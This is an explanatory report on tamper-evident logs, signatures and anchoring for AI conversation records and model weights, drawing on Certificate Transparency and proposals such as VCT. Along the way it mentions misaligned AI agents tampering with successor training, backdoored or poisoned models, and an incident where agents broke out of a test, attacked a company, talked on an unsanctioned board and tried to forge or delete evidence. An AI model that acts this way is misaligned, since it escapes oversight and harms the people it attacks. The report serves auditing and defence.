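# Tamper-evident logs and signed deployments as protection for AI conversation records and model weights

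## What it means to protect a record or a model from unauthorised change

Companies that run AI systems store records of what users asked and what the system answered, as well as the model that produces the answers, which is a very large file of numbers. Other people have to take both on trust. Both are ordinary digital data, so anyone with the right access can change them without leaving a visible mark. Security engineers have had ways to expose such changes for decades, including logs that can be added to but not edited, digital signatures, and rules about who may approve a change. Engineers are now working out how far these methods apply to AI.

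A conversation record holds, at a minimum, the user's prompt, the system's answer, the time, and the version of the model that answered. The version matters because companies keep replacing their models, and a complaint about an answer is hard to pursue if nobody can tell which model gave it. Such records are already used in court. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for verifiable chatbot transcripts, cites the criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht*, where an affidavit used the defendant's ChatGPT queries to infer intent. It also cites two civil suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the plaintiffs submitted conversation records as evidence of a defective product. According to the paper, trust in the records in these cases depended on things like seized devices, later admissions, or the assumption that nobody had altered the platform's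 logs. Screenshots are easy to forge, exported text is easy to edit, and a sharing link often leads to a page that the company can still change.

The weights of a model are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A person can learn almost nothing by reading them, so an altered file looks much like the original. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect crude damage to the weights to be easy to spot, because developers save snapshots during training and a sudden drop in performance would stand out. They are more concerned that someone could train a poisoned model separately and replace the real one with it.

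Users talk to a deployment, which consists of the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation) and the software that runs the model. Changing any one of these can change the answers, even if the others stay the same. For example, *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in a model's computational graph, which specifies the operations to run and their order. A check on the weights alone misses these backdoors.

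### Integrity, secrecy and detection

In security, data has integrity if nobody has changed, added to or removed any of it without authority. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see it. A thief who copies a model's weights breaks their confidentiality but not their integrity, and someone who replaces the weights does the reverse. Encryption alone does not guarantee integrity, because whoever holds the key can decrypt a stored conversation, edit it and encrypt it again. Banerjee and Aarne complain that theft of weights has had a detailed threat model, from the research organisation RAND, but tampering has had no equivalent.

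Preventing a change is different from detecting one, but official definitions of integrity blur the two. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than twenty definitions of *integrity* from government documents. One refers to preventing unauthorised modification, another to the ability to detect even minute changes, and a third requires data to be complete as well as unaltered. Passwords and access permissions are meant to prevent changes, while most of the cryptography in this field only detects them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* is the specification for public logs of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. In it, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) acknowledge that the logs do not stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but let the people it affects find out.

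A permission system treats an edit as authorised if the account that made it had the right to make it. When a company edits its own records, every account involved may have that right, in which case the system flags nothing. Detecting changes is therefore useful here, although for a hospital or a bank it would be a poor substitute for preventing them.

### Who might make the change

An outsider might break into the company's systems. If a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, the outsider can also attack them during distribution. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account, and someone who intercepts the weights between a download site and the user.

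An employee has legitimate access and knows where the monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack on a model as moderately likely, with the threat of prosecution as some deterrent. They categorise misaligned AI agents separately, since a model that works inside the company might tamper with the training of its successor. However, such an agent has much the same access as an employee.

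Users can alter records too. A user in a dispute with the company may have a motive to crop a screenshot or rewrite an exported conversation.

The remaining party is the operator, the organisation that runs the service, acting as a whole or on its leaders' orders. It is the hardest party to guard against because it runs the defences against everyone else, and those defences don't bind the operator itself. It administers the access controls that keep outsiders out, enforces the two-person approval rule that restrains a single employee, and holds the copy of a conversation that exposes a user's forged screenshot. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Xing and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry in court, where one side presents records and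 the other has no reliable way to tell whether they are genuine, complete or selectively assembled.

A company can also change its records without bad faith, for example by losing some conversations in a database migration and filling the gap from an old backup. To an outsider, this looks the same as deliberate tampering.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume an untrusted logger. Auditors check the logger by challenging it to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier contents. Most of the rest of the paper is about how to issue and answer these challenges.

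### The tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes an input of any length and returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input that matches a given hash. A 32-byte hash can therefore stand in for a file of weights that fills several disks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies periodically compare the model they are serving with a reference hash. They add that this is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed reference.

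A hash does not identify who produced it, so an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this problem because the signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. The signature does not show that the data are true. The signer can also sign a different version later, although anyone who kept the first signature and the data it covers can show that the signer signed the earlier version.

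Signatures can also become easier to forge over time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to move from signature algorithms that quantum computers threaten to newer ones. Then on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. This may matter little for a signature that has to hold for a few seconds, but a conversation record might be needed as evidence in court ten years from now. Anyone who can forge the operator's old signature by then can produce a "signed" record of anything. A scheme meant to last needs either the newer signatures or a dated hash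 that another party has held since before the old algorithm failed.

Signing each record separately does not reveal a missing one. A hash chain does, because each link includes the one before. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling and logging what AI agents do, uses the standard construction, which in simplified form is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone alters or removes record 3, then h₃ changes, so h₄ changes, and so on to the end of the log. A person who has kept only the latest hash can detect a change to anything earlier.

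To check one record in a chain, the checker has to follow every link from that record to the end. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. An inclusion proof is the handful of hashes needed to compute the root from one record without seeing any other records.

Versioning saves each change as a new version and keeps the old one. For example, editing version 14 of a system prompt creates version 15, and version 14 stays available for comparison. A version number is only a label, but storing a hash beside it ties it to exact contents.

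Write-once storage is hardware on which nobody can overwrite existing data. The relevant NIST control, reproduced on myctrl.tools, counts recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as write-once but excludes tapes and USB drives with a write-protect switch. It covers a record only from when the system writes it to the audit trail. Open Security Architecture lists two companion controls, one for keeping the records on a physically separate system and one for protecting them cryptographically. All of these help against an intruder, but the owner of the archive can still replace a disc with a new one that has different contents.

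Change control is the set of rules on who may propose, approve, release and reverse a change. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise the release of a new model. They also want an independent check that the deployed model matches the approved one, and a log of who approved it, what testing it underwent and how it should behave. They concede that such security measures slow companies down, and that this keeps companies from adopting them.

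### One changed word in a log of eight records

Suppose a log holds eight conversation records, and in record 3 the system told a user that a dose of a medicine was "unsafe". Someone changes the word to "safe". In the tree below, h3 is the hash of record 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined, and so on upwards. An asterisk marks every hash that the edit changes.

```
                      root*
                /               \
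          h1234*                 h5678
          /     \               /     \
       h12      h34*         h56      h78
       /  \     /  \         /  \     /  \
     h1   h2  h3*  h4      h5   h6  h7   h8
```

The new word gives a new h3. That gives a new h34, which gives a new h1234, which gives a new root. The other eleven hashes stay as they were. (In the version that Laurie and colleagues specify, the software puts a zero byte in front of a record before hashing it and a byte of value one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a point inside the tree as a record.)

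Suppose the user kept a copy of the original root and later asks for record 3 with its inclusion proof, which consists of h4, h12 and h5678. The user hashes the record, then joins the result with h4 and hashes again to get h34. Repeating this step with h12 gives h1234, and repeating it with h5678 gives a root. This root matches the saved one if the operator returns the original record, but the operator cannot feasibly find three hashes that would make the altered record match.

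Without the saved root, the same check cannot detect tampering. Anyone who holds the whole log can change the word, recompute the four hashes on the path, and present the new root as the original. The operator also holds the signing key, so the new root can carry a valid signature. Every inclusion proof from the rewritten log will then work. *Verifiable data structures*, Certificate Transparency's introduction to these logs, explains that an auditor with no record of past roots cannot detect that an operator has recalculated the tree around a tampered record.

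Checking a record takes little computation even in a large log, because each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Eight records need three hashes, a thousand need about ten, and a billion need about 30, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu et al., 2019) uses the same 960-byte proof in an example based on WhatsApp's billion users. In a chain of a billion records, a checker would have to follow half a billion links on average, or 16 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach give 800 megabytes as an example of the trace a classic chain might require to prove a single event.

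The same efficiency helps a forger. Rewriting one record in the billion-record tree means recomputing only 31 hashes, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The protection comes entirely from an external anchor, which is a copy of the root kept outside the operator's control.

A root is only 32 bytes long, so it can be stored in many places. Users can keep it on their own devices. *Mandato* has its checkpoints timestamped under an established internet standard, and is intended to use "qualified" timestamps and seals, which carry a presumption of integrity under European Union law. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, writes its anchors to a blockchain. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, provides for cosigners, which are separate services that sign the state of a log as they have seen it. A log that keeps growing also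 needs consistency proofs, which show that a later version contains the earlier one unchanged. It also needs some defence against split views, in which the operator shows different people different logs.

Even when handled properly, a saved root shows only that something in the log has changed. The original answer can't be recovered from its 32 bytes, so a user who wants to prove what the answer was also needs a copy of the record. Nor can the root reveal changes made before it was saved. An operator that releases a root once a day can rewrite that day's conversations until the root is released.

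### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash fixes whatever the software received, including errors and lies, so it cannot show that a record was true and complete when it was made. The design of *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal, since the system protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that every event does. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives examples of failures that can occur before logging, such as uncaptured messages between agents, spoofed records of tool use, and an approved action that differs from the one the agent carried out. *Mandato* promises auditors a check of "completeness", but a chain of hashes can establish completeness only for entries that were once in the log. Similarly, a developer can unknowingly sign a model that already contains a backdoor, and the signature will still be valid. Banerjee and Aarne cite research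 by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The protection a reference copy gives depends on who holds it, whether the copy is a root, a hash of the weights or an earlier version of a system prompt. A company that stores the copy on another of its own servers gains some protection against intruders and perhaps against a lone employee. To protect against the company itself, the copy has to be held by someone who would refuse a request to replace it and who has no strong reason to agree.

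Tamper-evident logs depend on someone checking them. In *Verifiable Data Structures*, Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter (2015) describe the aim as moving from pure trust to "trust but verify". Ordinary users can easily confirm that an entry is in the log, but a full audit means downloading everything, and they expect only a small number of dedicated auditors to do it. That division suits public data such as website certificates. Private conversations are harder, because a stranger who monitors the log should not be able to read them, and the person best placed to notice that "unsafe" has become "safe" is the one who had the conversation. If that person never saved a root, perhaps because they didn't know there was one to save, the operator can rewrite the log and every check that anyone runs will still pass.

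## How Certificate Transparency proves that a log was not rewritten

A user can check an unchanging log by comparing its root with a saved one, but the root changes whenever the operator adds a record. The user then needs a way to tell whether the operator only added records or also altered or removed old ones. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, provides a short proof for this. The user also needs to know whether the operator is showing everyone the same log, and for that Certificate Transparency depends on outsiders who compare what they have seen.

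### From linked timestamps to the history tree

Around 1990 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta looked for a way to timestamp a digital document so that nobody could backdate it, not even the service issuing the timestamps. In their linked scheme, the service puts a hash of the previous timestamp into each new one. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert a new timestamp between two that its customers already hold.

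Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied hash chains to audit logs in the late 1990s. Their design assumed a computer that is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over. Entries from before the break-in stay protected, but the intruder can write anything afterwards. This assumption is reasonable for a hacked server, but a company that falsifies its own records may have done so from the first entry.

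Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the logger is never honest. Many clients send events to the logger, which builds the log and signs a new root after each event. The design relies on a client only while that client is submitting an event. The client must pass the signed root to auditors at once, so that it cannot later help the logger alter that event. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. Their data structure, the history tree, is a Merkle tree. The logger can rebuild any earlier root from it by leaving out the newer records and recomputing the hashes above them.

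Crosby and Wallach also argue that audits have to be frequent. If the logger knows that nobody will compare a certain root with later ones, it can roll the log back, replace an event and continue from there. With a hash chain, comparing two roots means reading every event between them, which is too slow to do often. The history tree reduces the work to a few hashes.

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on a desktop computer from 2007. They repeated four million log entries from eleven machines at Rice University twenty times to get 80 million. The prototype added 1,750 events a second, and signing took 83% of the time, according to their conference slides. Moving the signing to other machines raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The prototype could produce more than 8,000 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, but only 30 a second when the requests were scattered across the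 whole log. Disputes over old conversations would be more like the scattered requests, though few people are likely to make them at the same moment. A busy chatbot service could also avoid most of the time spent signing by signing one root for each batch of records.

Each node in the tree can also carry a label, such as the amount of the largest transaction beneath it. An operator could then delete every transaction below an agreed amount and prove that it had deleted nothing larger.

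### A public log of website certificates

A browser trusts a website's key because a certificate authority has vouched for it. Browsers accept hundreds of these authorities, and a mistake or break-in at any of them can produce a valid certificate for someone else's site. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes how an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, obtained a valid certificate for google.com in July 2011. The certificate came to light only on 28 August, when large-scale attacks on users in Iran were discovered.

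*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described a public log that anyone could audit. A certificate authority usually submits each certificate to a logger, which replies with a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. The logger then adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the new root. Monitors download every entry, keep their own copies and look for suspicious certificates, such as ones that a site's owner never requested. Auditors check that the logger has kept its promises and that each new root extends the earlier ones. A browser can do some of this auditing.

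The mathematics does not force an authority to log a certificate, but some browsers reject certificates that lack a log's signed promise to include them. This pressure seems to work. In September 2015, Google employees found certificates that nobody at Google had requested for two of its subdomains, three days after a Symantec subsidiary had issued them.

Dowling and colleagues proved that a dishonest logger cannot present two different sets of entries for one root or prove the inclusion of an entry that is missing from the set. Nor can it produce a valid consistency proof between two roots unless the later log begins with all the entries of the earlier one, in the same order. These results assume only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. They further proved that a monitor cannot falsely accuse an honest logger of breaking a promise, a result that also assumes nobody can forge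 signatures.

The proofs do not ensure that anyone acts on what the log shows. A monitor's duty to report a fraudulent certificate it finds comes from its contract with the site's owner.

### A consistency proof from four records to seven

Suppose an auditor saved the root of a log when it held four records. Call this root R4. The log now holds seven records, and the operator has signed a new root, R7. Under the 2013 standard the tree looks like this:

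```
                     R7
               /            \
             R4              h567
           /    \           /    \
        h12      h34      h56     h7
        / \      / \      / \
      h1   h2  h3   h4  h5   h6
```

The first four records fill the left half of the tree, so the old root survives inside the new tree as an ordinary hash. The auditor already has R4 and needs only h567, the hash that covers records 5 to 7. The check, leaving out the prefix byte mentioned earlier, is

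H(R4 ∥ h567) = R7

Suppose the operator changed record 2 before adding the new records. The left half of the operator's tree now has a different hash, R4′, and the new root is the hash of R4′ joined with h567. To pass the check, the operator would need a value that gives the same root when joined with the auditor's R4 and hashed. The operator would then have two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can find if the hash function is sound.

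The auditor does not need to see any of the records or know in advance whether h567 is correct. If it is wrong, the root hash the auditor computes will not match the one the log published.

Starting from three records takes more work because the old root, R3, appears nowhere in the new tree. R3 was the hash of h12 and h3, but record 3 has since been paired with record 4. The operator sends h12, h3, h4 and h567. The auditor first uses h12 and h3 to rebuild R3, then uses all four hashes to rebuild R7. Because the same h12 and h3 go into both calculations, the operator can't use one version of the early records for the old root and another for the new. Even in a log of a billion records, a consistency proof needs at most about 31 hashes.

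This proof shows only that the log's earlier records were not changed. Records 5 to 7 could contain anything, and the operator could have shown the root R7 to this auditor alone.

### Split views and the people who can expose them

A company could keep two versions of its conversation log. Record 3 might call a dose of medicine "unsafe" in the version shown to a user and "safe" in the version shown to a court. Each version grows normally and has properly signed roots. Because each is internally consistent, all its inclusion and consistency proofs work, and neither the user nor the court can discover the problem alone.

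If a log operator shows two people different versions of the log, they can discover it by comparing the signed roots they received. Two signed roots that cover the same number of records but have different hashes prove misconduct, and anyone with the operator's public key can verify this. If the versions have different lengths, the two people can ask for a consistency proof between the roots, which the operator cannot produce.

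In Certificate Transparency, this exchange of roots is called gossip. Browsers can pass signed promises back to the websites concerned, use web servers as shared pools of signed roots, or report directly to a trusted auditor. Gossip can compromise privacy, because a browser that asks about a certificate may reveal which site its user visited. It also requires enough people to take part, and an operator that knows which users never compare anything can show the false log only to them.

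A witness is an independent service that does this comparison routinely. It stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a newer one only after receiving a valid consistency proof. The cosigners in IETF's draft on Merkle tree certificates can act as witnesses. Suppose a user's software accepts a root only with signatures from three of five witnesses. The operator then needs six signatures to get two conflicting roots accepted, so at least one of the five witnesses has to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

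Witnesses see only hashes, which makes them suitable for logs of private conversations. For the same reason, they will sign the root of a log full of false records, as long as the operator never changes those records.

### How the Yeti 2022 log failed

On 30 June 2021 Google's monitoring found a fault in Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert, and others reported the same problem. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, traced it to a single flipped bit in the hash of one record, at position 65,562,066. On the policy mailing list, a member who signed as Andrew posted the correct hash and the one in the log. In text form they were identical except that the correct one began with "ty69" and the one in the log with "ti69".

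He thought a cosmic ray or another hardware error was the most likely explanation. The hashes support this, because only one bit differed, whereas a deliberate change to the certificate would have altered about half the bits of its hash. An operator that had changed a record therefore could not blame such an error. O'Brien also found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

The log was still beyond repair because DigiCert had already signed roots built on the wrong hash. Correcting the hash would have produced new roots that contradicted the signed ones. Keeping it would have required finding a certificate that matched it, which is computationally infeasible. In another log, Nimbus 2018, the signed root was correct and only the returned entries were wrong, so the operator could correct them. Andrew Ayer, who has run a certificate monitor for nine years, makes the same distinction between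 recoverable and irrecoverable failures in his talk on log failures.

Chrome stopped counting new promises from Yeti 2022 on 21 July 2021. Existing certificates kept working if they also carried a promise from a log still in service. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) reported no effect on web users. DigiCert later lost other logs. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) reported unrecoverable database failures, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced another retirement after unrecoverable errors.

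The checks caught a one-bit error in a log of more than 65 million records, and the web kept working because other logs held the same certificates. A company that kept its users' conversations in a single log could detect such an error but would have no other log to fall back on.

### When a company keeps its own log

Certificate Transparency divides the work among parties with different interests. Several companies run logs, and anyone can read the entries. A site's owner knows which of its certificates are genuine, and browser makers can drop a log that misbehaves.

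An AI company that logs its own conversations writes the records, signs the root hashes and answers requests for proofs. It probably also supplies the app that checks those proofs. Outsiders cannot check the log for false entries because the conversations are private. There is also no independent browser that rejects an answer without a signed promise to log it.

The log is particularly vulnerable when a record is first entered. Crosby and Wallach rely on the client to submit the right event, but if the company's own server acts as the client, the company can log an altered answer from the start, and every later proof will confirm the altered version. To detect this, the user's device would have to hash the exchange itself and request an inclusion proof soon afterwards, which is roughly the idea behind account-level logs of chats.

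*Agent Flight Recorder* gives Amazon's CloudTrail as a commercial example of the problem. CloudTrail records activity in customers' cloud accounts and chains together digests of its log files. Customers can check the chain, but they have to trust Amazon as the operator, so the chain is of little use in a dispute involving Amazon.

A company can fix some of this by sending its root hashes to outsiders. Sending one a minute takes only 46 kilobytes a day and reveals nothing about what people wrote. Sigstore already runs a shared public log for software signatures. Agreeing on who should receive the hashes is harder than sending them, particularly if the people who might later complain have no say.

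### Two designs for the records of AI agents

AI agents take actions as well as answering questions, so their logs have to cover commands, approvals and messages between agents. Two proposals from 2026 anchor these records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, while keeping the records in private storage.

*Agent Flight Recorder* turns each action into a record that runs from what the model proposed to what the software actually did, including any human approval. After every hundred records it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the previous anchor:

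Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the root of the latest batch. Rₜ is the 32-byte value that goes to the blockchain with a pointer to its predecessor, so deleting a whole batch breaks the sequence.

The developers measured a median time of 48 microseconds per record, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage of 512 bytes per record, compared with 272. They also sent 100 transactions to a test version of Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, to measure how much computation an anchor uses. From this they estimated that anchoring 100,000 records would cost $2.30 on Base and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both prices are projections based on an assumed network fee and an assumed Ether price of $2,500.

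Frequent anchoring leaves less time for tampering but costs more. The estimates below are for 100,000 records on the cheaper network, at one record a second.

| Records per anchor | Time before the next anchor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 |

The developers also tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing those at the last record because no later record could reveal the change. Adding the Merkle trees caught all of them. Neither method caught forked logs, in which a second history branches off from the genuine one, but comparing the logs with the anchors caught every fork. The mathematics predicts these perfect scores, so they mostly show that the prototype works as intended. All but 38 of the records were synthetic.

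A blockchain only partly solves the split-view problem. A checker still has to know which anchoring account is official, and the operator announces this separately. An operator could tell two customers about two different accounts and maintain an anchored history in each. The design treats the earlier of two conflicting anchors from one account as genuine, but this rule doesn't help if nobody knows about the other account. The operator can also delay an anchor while it edits the batch, and only someone watching the schedule would notice.

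*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes an architecture but presents no working system or measured costs. The proposal was prompted by a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the paper, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Some agents tried to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

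The paper proposes anchoring important events, such as approvals and the use of outside tools, one by one, and anchoring routine messages in batches. Software must convert each record to a standard form before hashing it. Otherwise, two systems might store the same event with its fields in a different order and get different hashes, which would look like tampering.

According to the paper, an anchor shows that data existed by a certain time. A record anchored on 3 March could have been created that morning or in January. The order of anchors may not match the order of events, because network fees and delays affect when each anchor arrives.

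If a system anchors only bare hashes, a company could anchor two versions of the same conversation, wait for a dispute, and produce the one that suits it. Both versions would have a valid date. To rule this out, the log needs a single numbered place for each turn of the conversation, and the user needs a receipt for what was recorded there.

### How evidence ages

The guarantees described so far depend on nobody being able to forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. Crosby and Wallach state this assumption explicitly. Their prototype used 1024-bit DSA signatures and the SHA-1 hash function, although they already recommended stronger choices in 2009. The assumption no longer holds for SHA-1, because researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

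The question became more pressing for signatures in December 2026. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies' assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The next day NIST (2026), having assessed research reported by Anthropic, expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their move to them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this research seems to be Anthropic's published work on lattices, which leaves the undisclosed findings unaddressed. He adds that NIST plans a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, so the transition plan that Moody and colleagues published in October may soon be replaced.

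The joint statement of 5 December covers the undisclosed findings. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI explain that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had expected switching their own systems to take several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

None of these official statements names the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that guidance from the US National Security Agency singled out 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures, but still allowed larger curves and RSA as stopgaps. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curves and RSA. Hurst's caution about the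 wording seems right, but according to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier has written publicly that a reliable source told him one of the 256-bit curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. It would be unwise to rely on 256-bit curves alone for evidence that has to last ten years.

Certificate logs may sign with P-256, and Ethereum transactions use another 256-bit curve. If both curves were broken, a forger could sign new roots or send new anchors in an operator's name. Anchors already on the blockchain would be harder to replace because many computers hold copies of them.

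If a signature scheme is broken, a forger can backdate records because a signature does not contain a trustworthy date. Anyone, not just the company, can then sign in the company's name. A user could forge a transcript dated 2026, and the company could dismiss a genuine one as a forgery. A hash anchored before the break makes it possible to tell them apart, because only the genuine transcript has an inclusion proof that leads to that hash.

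If the anchor is itself a timestamp with the same kind of signature, a forger can backdate it too, unless it is renewed before such signatures can be forged. Everything after 2026 in the following timeline is hypothetical.

| Year | What happens | What a checker can rely on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The company signs a conversation record and adds it to its log. An outside service timestamps the root. Both use a 256-bit elliptic curve. | The signatures and the hash tree |
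| 2027 | Another service issues a new timestamp with a post-quantum signature. It covers the root, the old signature and the old timestamp. | The same, plus the new timestamp |
| 2029 | Researchers publish a practical way to forge the 2026 signatures. | The 2027 timestamp and the hash tree |
| 2033 | SHA-256 starts to look weak. The company hashes the original records again with a stronger function and has the new root timestamped together with the old one. | Both trees |
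| 2036 | Someone finds two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. | The new tree and its timestamp |

In 2030 a court could check the 2027 timestamp, which is still sound, and learn that the record and its original signature existed two years before the attack was published. Without the 2027 timestamp, the court would have only a signature and a timestamp dated 2026, both of which anyone could have forged in 2029.

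This reasoning is weakened because people may find an attack long before they publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found have always existed, and Soghoian asks who found them first. If a forger had the method in 2026, a record timestamped in 2027 could already be a forgery. It is safer for several independent holders to keep copies of the root, because those copies don't depend on any signature. A user's own copy is enough to convince that user, but a court would want one from somebody with no stake in the case.

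Post-quantum signatures are also much larger than P-256 signatures, which take 64 bytes. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes. The IETF's draft on Merkle tree certificates addresses this by building public logging into the certificate itself. The larger size is a good reason for a conversation log to sign one Merkle root per batch of records.

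A failure of the hash function would do more damage, because the tree and the proofs by Dowling and colleagues depend on it. Nothing published in December suggests that such a failure is near. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* uses the longer SHA-512 in its examples as a precaution for long-lived records, and notes that NIST still approves SHA-256.

The first sign that the hash function is failing would probably be a collision, in which someone constructs two inputs with the same hash. The operator could exploit this because it produces the records. It could prepare two versions of an answer with the same hash, log one and later present the other, and the saved root would match both. An outsider couldn't replace an existing record this way, because the replacement would have to match a hash that is already fixed.

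A new timestamp on the old root does not protect the records if the old hash function is broken, because the root contains only old hashes. Someone has to rehash the original records with a new function before that happens, and an auditor has to confirm at that time that the records match the old root. A user who kept a copy of the conversation can rehash it themselves, but a user who kept only the root has to rely on the company to still have the original and rehash it.

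## A design for signed chatbot transcripts

An append-only log suits website certificates because nobody rewrites old ones. Chatbot users, however, reword and resend questions, ask for second answers, delete whole conversations, and switch between phone and laptop. In 2026, Xing and colleagues presented Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), a prototype intended to make such records tamper-evident. Each account has its own private record, and the user and the company both sign the record's root after every change.

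### Why an append-only log does not fit chats

Suppose a user dislikes an answer and asks for another. The company could append the second answer to the log, but a flat list would not show that the two answers are alternatives, or which one the user replied to. Deletion is even harder to handle, because with an append-only log the company can only add a note that the user deleted the conversation, and the original record remains.

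A fork in a certificate log's history proves misconduct, but chatbot users create forks whenever they regenerate an answer. A checker therefore has to distinguish the user's forks from any the company made. Because the conversations are private, VCT leaves this checking to the user's own devices.

### From one exchange to the whole account

VCT treats a question and its answer as a single exchange. The hash of an exchange, in simplified notation, is

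h = H(p ∥ Q ∥ A ∥ M ∥ F ∥ t)

where p is the hash of the previous exchange (all zeros if there is none), Q is the question, A is the answer, M describes the model, F describes any uploaded files and t is the time. M includes the model's name and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

An implementation has to mark where each field ends. If it simply joined the fields, someone could move the word "No" from the start of an answer to the end of the question without changing the hash.

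The exchanges on one branch form a hash chain, so changing any exchange changes the hash of the latest one, called the tail. A Merkle tree over the tails of a conversation's branches gives the conversation root, and another over the roots of all the conversations in an account gives the account root. The user and the company each sign the account root together with the time. In the diagram below, conversation A has two branches because the user asked for a second answer.

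```
              account root (signed by user and company)
                 /                        \
      root of conversation A      root of conversation B
            /        \                     |
       tail h2     tail h2′             tail h5
          |           |                    |
     exchange 2   exchange 2′          exchange 5
           \         /                     |
           exchange 1                     ...
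```

The company's server stores the text. A device only needs to keep its keys, a few timestamps, the latest account root it has checked and the two signatures on that root. All of a user's devices derive the same signing key from a long random secret and the user's login password. A new device can get the secret from an old one by scanning a QR code, and the user then types the password.

### Following one conversation

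Suppose a user has had one exchange about a medicine in conversation A, and now asks on a phone whether a certain dose is safe. The system answers that it is unsafe. The server and the phone add this exchange in four steps:

1. The server hashes the new exchange together with the old tail, h1, to get h2. It puts h2 in the place of h1, recomputes the account root and signs it.
2. The server sends the phone the answer, the signed root and the hashes needed to check the change.
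3. The phone confirms that h1 belonged to the account root it had saved. It then works out h2 and the new account root for itself, and signs the new root if the two results match.
4. The server checks the phone's signature and stores the new state.

In an account with 100 conversations, this adds about 400 bytes to the exchange: seven 32-byte hashes, the old and new roots, and two 64-byte signatures.

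The user then asks for another answer, and the system calls the dose safe. The server leaves exchange 2 unchanged and starts a new branch from exchange 1, with its own tail, h2′. The account root now depends on both answers, so the company cannot later remove whichever turns out to be wrong without changing the root.

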